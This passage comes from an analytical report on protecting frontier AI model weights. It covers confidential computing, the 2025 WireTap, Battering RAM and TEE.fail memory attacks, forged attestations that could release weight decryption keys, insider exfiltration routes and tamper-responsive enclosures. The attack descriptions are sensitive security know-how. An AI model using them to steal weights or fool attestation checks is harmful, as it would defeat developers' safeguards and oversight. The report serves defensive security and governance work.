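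Training slowed more, by 10 to 13 percent on eight chips, because the chips have to exchange a lot of encrypted data. The tests covered one server, so they don't measure the slowdown across many machines. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low estimate, although Chrapek and Copik's figures for the older chip also suggest that the slowdown can be modest. None of these speed measurements shows whether the protection works.

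### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks on the main processors that provide this protection. The attacks exploited weaknesses in how the processors encrypt data in memory. All three required cheap hardware and physical access to a server.

WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from a group that included KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. TEE.fail, by many of the WireTap researchers, extended the earlier work to newer servers.

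| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to an Intel server with an older type of memory | Under $1,000 | The key that signs the server's attestations |
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to the motherboard of an Intel or AMD server with an older type of memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a newer Intel or AMD server, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel systems and other signing keys from AMD systems |

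Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs cheaply from second-hand parts. The low price matters more for a criminal group or a lone technician than for a government, which could have afforded the old price.

The attacks can also be quick. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the WireTap team extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* quotes a press account that calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack. In the timing model for vaults, these are the dwell times once the thief is at the server with everything prepared. Guards would have little time to interrupt him there, and KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace for them to find afterwards.

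For model weights, losing the attestation key may be worse than losing whatever is in one server's memory. A thief with the attestation key could forge proof that an ordinary computer is a protected one. A key service that accepted the forgery would send him the decryption key for the weights, even if he had never touched the machine that normally runs the model. Dividing the decryption key among five services would not help if all five accepted the same forgery.

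Chuang and colleagues did something close to this. They passed the attestation check for Nvidia's AI processors while running programs without protection, using an attestation from a different computer. Their targets included several blockchain systems and a website for chatting with a language model, but not the weights of a major developer's model. A developer that also checked each server's location and which processor it contained would have been harder to deceive.

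### Vendors' replies and later fixes

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop attackers with this kind of physical access. Intel said, as it had in 2021, that its memory encryption offered only limited confidentiality against such attackers. It also said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no fixes for Battering RAM in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), or for TEE.fail in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

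The replies are consistent with the vendors' published limits, and a locked data centre makes these attacks harder. But KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government could have the necessary access. A developer that rents computers may have adopted confidential computing so that it wouldn't have to trust those people. RAND's SL4 and SL5 also require enclaves with protection against physical attack, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The vendors say the affected processors don't provide that protection by themselves.

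Intel recommends a stronger mode on its newer processors that can detect changes to memory, which gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode helps less against a thief who only reads the encrypted data. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future because Intel has told them it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

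Since the TEE.fail disclosure, some operators have begun to check whether a server is in a secure data centre, or to accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places. Intel similarly suggests that owners use certificates to prove which machines they control. These checks would stop a thief from using an attestation forged with a processor of his own. But they also depend on denial of access, because they work only if guards keep thieves away from the approved machines. Hardware that erases its keys when someone opens it could add further protection.

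Tom's Hardware reported on research presented at a 2026 conference in which a malicious cloud host could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations without physical access. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the security system on NVIDIA's AI processors as complex and proprietary, with few published specifications, which makes it hard for independent researchers to analyse.

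AMD refused to fix the 2025 memory attacks, but its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced updates from December 2025 for a separate flaw that also required physical access. AMD considered both outside its promised protection. Software updates could reduce the danger from the separate flaw, whereas the memory attacks exploit the design of the hardware.

### People and programs that may read the weights

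Even perfect hardware would release the key to an approved program, so a thief can try to get his own code approved. If he compromises the computers on which engineers write or build the loading program, he can add a function that sends out the weights. The program's fingerprint would still match, because the developer would have approved the altered version.

Several people can share control over that approval. In Anthropic's design, the loader would run only programs that a secure server had signed after more than one engineer reviewed the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend that different parties build the loader separately and compare the results. The comparison would reveal an addition made during one of the builds but not a flaw that reviewers had missed in the shared source code, so both organizations also advise keeping the loader small.

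Anthropic suggested it might also limit outgoing data from the servers that hold plaintext weights. This would slow a malicious program that tried to send out the weights, but not one that could read the key and send that instead. The limit therefore works best when the thief doesn't already have an encrypted copy of the model.

Encryption also can't stop misuse by someone who has access to the running model. A thief with an employee's password might ask it for dangerous information, and for many purposes he may not need to take the weights. The developer has to prevent this with access controls and monitoring.

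The largest remaining gap is probably inside the developer's research groups. A service for customers can run a finished model through a small fixed program, but researchers need to train models, examine them and try out changes. If the developer gives researchers unencrypted weights for that work, encrypting the copies in its data centres won't stop a researcher from taking the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways to narrow the gap for models that need SL4 or SL5. The developer can harden the training servers, encrypt the finished weights and immediately destroy the readable copy. Or it can train the model inside an enclave from the start, so that even its own staff never hold readable weights. The second method is stronger, but researchers would need approved tools for every task that now requires direct access to the weights, and each tool would be another program permitted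 to read them.

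## Can hardware that erases its keys withstand physical capture?

A machine that runs an encrypted model has to hold the key to the model's weights, so a thief who seizes the machine may get both the key and the weights. Tamper-responsive hardware is meant to prevent this by detecting physical intrusion and erasing its secrets before the thief can read them. It has protected keys for decades in hardware security modules, which are small secure computers that store keys and calculate with them. AI processors run much hotter than these modules, and a data centre has thousands of such processors.

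### Resistance, evidence and response

A tamper-resistant device is hard to get into, a tamper-evident one shows afterwards that someone got in, and a tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion and acts on it. *Physical Security*, a manual page from Entrust, which makes such devices, gives an epoxy coating as an example of tamper resistance and a seal on the case as an example of tamper evidence.

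Evidence of tampering is enough if the owner can still act on it. Inspectors who find a broken seal on a container of nuclear material can check the contents. But by the time a developer finds a broken seal on a server, a thief may already have taken the key and decrypted the weights, so the device has to respond during the attack.

### Inside a responsive module

A responsive module needs an enclosure that detects intrusion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an enclosure whose walls contain a fine conductor. A circuit constantly measures the conductor's electrical properties, which change if someone breaks through the wall.

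It also needs environmental sensors, because a thief may try to disturb the module without opening it. According to Tech Monitor, IBM claimed that its 4758, a module on a plug-in card, erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme heat or cold. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* notes that each type of sensor detects a specific attack, so a module needs several.

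A battery keeps the sensors working when the module is unplugged, for example while someone is carrying it away.

The last part is a small secret that the module can erase quickly. In *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) explain how their team at IBM did this in the 4758. They could not guarantee that an attack would leave enough power to overwrite the secrets, so they stored them in memory that loses its contents without power. The module erased the secrets by cutting the supply and draining what was left. Traces of the data can still survive under some conditions, and one job of the environmental sensors was to keep the module out of them.

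A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, while the weights may take up a terabyte. Erasing the key makes every copy of the encrypted file useless, wherever it is, without deleting any of the file's data. But this works only if no other copy of the key exists.

Another design stores no key. A physically unclonable function calculates the key from tiny variations in a piece of hardware, such as the conductor in the enclosure wall. Damage to the wall changes the measurements, so the module can no longer calculate the key. The design needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that producing the key may take seconds, which could be too slow for some attacks. They suggest adding active sensors, which respond in about a millisecond.

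### The timing condition

Three times, all measured for a single attack on a module, decide the outcome:

- D is the time from the start of the intrusion until a sensor detects it.
- E is the time the module then needs to erase the key.
- X is the time from the start of the intrusion until the thief has the key.

The key stays secret if D + E < X.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor detects the intrusion after 5 milliseconds, erasure takes 1 millisecond, and the thief would need an hour to reach the key. The module erases the key within 6 milliseconds, long before the thief could reach it.

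The condition resembles the one for a vault, where guards have to arrive and win before the attackers finish. The main difference is that a module that erases its key denies the task without any guard arriving, whereas a vault only delays attackers until guards come. The thief can take the module to another country and still have only an encrypted file.

However, this makes detection much more important than delay. If the sensors miss 2 percent of intrusions, the thief has a 2 percent chance of avoiding erasure, no matter how fast the circuit is. He can then work on the module for months in his own laboratory. He may also be able to buy identical modules and practise on them, which attackers can't do with a nuclear vault. Guards and locked doors are still useful because they limit how many modules a thief can steal.

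The condition also assumes that the thief has to break into the module. Key erasure offers no protection if the module releases the key or decrypts the weights in response to a command it accepts as legitimate.

### FIPS 140-3 and the Level 4 modules

The main US standard for these devices is Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3. It has four security levels, with physical requirements that become stricter at each level. Independent laboratories test products against the standard for a validation programme run by the American and Canadian governments. The table draws partly on *Physical Security*, a guide to the standard by the chipmaker AMD.

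| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial construction |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering |
| 3 | Immediate erasure of unprotected secrets when the module detects tampering at its openings, and either protection against abnormal conditions or testing under them |
| 4 | Detection and response across the entire enclosure, with built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately caused faults |

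The 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4, under the original version of the standard. At that level, the module had to withstand any physical attack the laboratory tried. Smith and colleagues also had to produce a formal proof that the software was secure within their model. Their full documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages.

The requirement to detect any penetration proved impractical, because no sensor can detect an infinitely small hole. IBM, the laboratory and the government had to agree on the smallest hole the module must detect, given the tools available at the time. A Level 4 certificate is therefore evidence that the module resists the tools and attacks the laboratory considered, and better tools could weaken that evidence.

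Making the enclosure in quantity was at least as hard as designing it. Weingart (1999) wrote in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor* that IBM's older designs had been either not good enough or not manufacturable. Smith and colleagues proposed a level between Levels 3 and 4. They worried that Level 4 might be too expensive for less valuable applications and that Level 3 was too weak, since filling a device with resin could be enough to pass.

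The public record since then is fairly good. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public case of anyone breaking them. This is limited evidence of their security, because the makers publish little about their defences and a government that broke one would probably keep it secret.

Petrie and Aarne add that someone did break an older IBM module. They may mean the case in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a page on a University of Cambridge website. According to the page, there was no known physical attack on the device, which suggests that the researchers extracted the key without breaching the enclosure. Smith and colleagues had already pointed out that the standard included open-ended physical attacks but no equivalent for software, and they recommended adding one.

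NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), the text of FIPS 140-3, says that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It leaves the operator to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Certificates also expire, after which the old tests no longer count as current assurance, even if no one has found a flaw. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, for IBM's 4770 module, had an end date of 21 September 2026 under the previous version of the standard.

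### From a card to an AI rack

A hardware security module can keep its secrets in a small sealed space. An AI accelerator, the processor that runs or trains a model, must hold the weights themselves in its memory, so it has more to erase than a key. Petrie and Aarne put the memory speed of Nvidia's H100 accelerator at about 3 terabytes a second. At that speed, overwriting its 80 gigabytes would take at least 27 milliseconds, and the chip would need to have power and work normally during that time.

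The chip could instead encrypt everything it writes to memory, which would again leave only a key to erase. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take about 11 percent of an H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits might reduce that share. The weights would still be readable inside the processor during calculations, so the enclosure would have to protect the processor too.

Heat is the most obvious obstacle. A single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 could produce about 86 kilowatts from these chips alone. The cooling system has to carry that heat through a wall that is supposed to let nothing through undetected. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the fast data links between chips create the same problem.

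A designer can put a very thin sensing layer between the chip and its cooler, or enclose the cooler too and let air or liquid pass through the enclosure's wall. For example, air could flow through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and liquid could circulate in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* describes a hardware security module whose outer case has vents with baffles behind them, a seal, and switches that detect when someone removes the lid. But the boundary certified at Level 3 is around a smaller module inside the case. An AI accelerator can't easily use this arrangement, because the part that needs the most protection also gives off the most heat.

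A larger enclosure is easier to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but it is harder to maintain. Ideally, nobody would open it once it is sealed. If 5 percent of chips fail each year (an invented figure), an enclosure with 72 chips has about a 97.5 percent chance of at least one failure in the first year (1 − 0.95⁷²), and about 16 of the 72 would fail within five years. To have 72 working chips at that point, the owner would have to start with about 93. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips, and note that spares suit some network layouts much better than others.

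A single intrusion into a large enclosure also exposes more chips. An enclosure the size of one chip avoids this, but the chipmaker has to help build it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Enclosures added to finished chips would be available sooner, but might be easier for a thief to separate from the chip.

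They also leave a gap in the supply chain, because someone could alter a chip before it gets its enclosure. Smith and colleagues raised a similar question about the 4758, asking how a customer who opens the box knows that the module inside is genuine and untouched. IBM designed the module to prove this itself. A data centre would need such proof for thousands of enclosures, including replacements for those that fail.

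### Designs and prototypes in 2025 and 2026

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for future AI accelerators to protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

The most detailed public design is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a secure enclosure with a second processor that checks how people use the chip. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), any tampering would make the system wipe the secrets on both chips. The system could also disable the AI chip permanently, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

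FlexHEG is meant to let a developer prove to a regulator or a rival country that it is keeping an agreement about AI, rather than to protect weights. The expected attacker is therefore the chip's owner. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) has a similar aim. It proposes spreading thousands of small circuits across a chip to stop it from running without a valid licence, and focuses mainly on unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more.

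This difference affects how strong an enclosure has to be. Suppose defeating one enclosure costs $5 million. Freeing 10,000 chips would then cost their owner $50 billion, which is probably far more than the chips are worth. But a thief who wants the weights may need to defeat only one enclosure, if it contains the key to the whole file. For a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, $5 million would be a bargain. An enclosure can therefore be strong enough to enforce an agreement but too weak to protect weights. A developer could reduce the difference by encrypting each chip's part of the model with a separate key.

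Petrie and Aarne think the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that governments can probably defeat them. They found it hard to estimate the cost per device, which is the number a developer would most need.

Less of this hardware exists than the proposals might suggest. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power use to check what the chip is doing, so it does not test an enclosure. A project listed by PL Network says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware. The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. These are the developers' own descriptions, which are much weaker evidence than an independent attempt to break in.

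The closest product on sale may be a server from Private Machines. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page about a business partner's product, calls it the first cloud-ready server certified at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2. If so, the technique can protect a whole server and not only a plug-in card, but protecting a rack of 72 accelerators would still be a much larger step.

One group has published tests of the response by itself. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), the write-up of a conference talk, reports eight attempts to destroy a graphics processor with small explosive charges. Four clearly destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker's conclusion that the method was effective and suitable for immediate use is too generous, because the results depended heavily on the arrangement,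 the tests used an older chip, and connecting the charge to a tamper detector was left for future work. Operators would also need permits and have to convince technicians that the equipment was safe to handle.

Nvidia has made more progress on encryption. Its Vera Rubin rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among 72 AI processors and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat. This protects data from someone who taps a link, but it does not detect an intrusion or erase anything. The 2025 attacks on protected memory required physical access to the server, which a responsive enclosure is meant to detect. However, nobody has extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on the high-performance chips used for AI training, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

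### The price of false alarms

A module that erases its key at the first sign of tampering will sometimes do so without an attack, because its sensors can detect a change in temperature or voltage but can't identify the cause. One small secure computer, which Jeff Geerling reviewed, can treat heat, cold or a low battery as tampering. In production mode, it then permanently disables itself, so an owner who forgets to replace the battery could lose the device.

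False alarms matter more in a large data centre. Suppose each of 10,000 enclosed chips has one false alarm every 100 years on average. The data centre would then have 100 a year, or about two a week. If each alarm erased only a working copy of a key, staff could check the machine and load the key again. But the interruption could be serious during training, when thousands of chips work together and one failure can stop them all.

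If each alarm destroyed the chip, the owner would lose about 1 percent of the chips a year, or 5 percent over five years. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent is acceptable in typical cases, and 5 percent if regulations require the system. The destroyed chips alone could use up the full 5 percent, before the owner had paid for any enclosures.

In the worst case, a module holds the only key to the only copies of the weights, and a false alarm would destroy the model for good. Designers of nuclear weapon locks face the same tradeoff.

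### Backup keys and staged responses

A developer can keep a backup key in a second module, preferably at another site. But the backup is another target, and a thief who gets it can decrypt any copy of the file, even if the first module erased its key. Dividing the key among several modules reduces this risk. The table uses invented probabilities. Each year, each module has a 1 percent chance of erasing its contents by mistake and a 0.1 percent chance of losing them to a thief, independently of the other modules.

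| Arrangement | Developer loses the key | Thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two modules, each with the whole key | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Three modules with shares, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

The second copy makes accidental loss 100 times less likely but doubles the risk of theft. Splitting the key into three shares lowers both risks. As with any divided key, the advantage shrinks if the modules have a common weakness, such as the same faulty sensor. The developer also has to protect whatever it uses to control the modules. Smith and colleagues noted that the people who authorize changes to a module keep their private keys outside it, so the module's security depends partly on how they store those keys.

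A staged response can make false alarms less disruptive. Some modules from the security company Thales lock when they detect tampering and stay locked until an authorized person clears the alarm or resets the module, according to the company's *Tamper Protection*. An AI server could similarly stop work when its temperature drifts, erase its key when someone breaks the enclosure, and disable the chip only in the most serious cases. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could also send a regular signal that all is well, so that staff can investigate any machine whose signal stops and withhold new keys from it.

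The stages must still satisfy the timing condition. A battery running down gives hours of warning, so the module can safely wait for a technician. A broken wall may leave much less time, and if the module waited for a person to confirm the intrusion, the secret would again depend on a human response.
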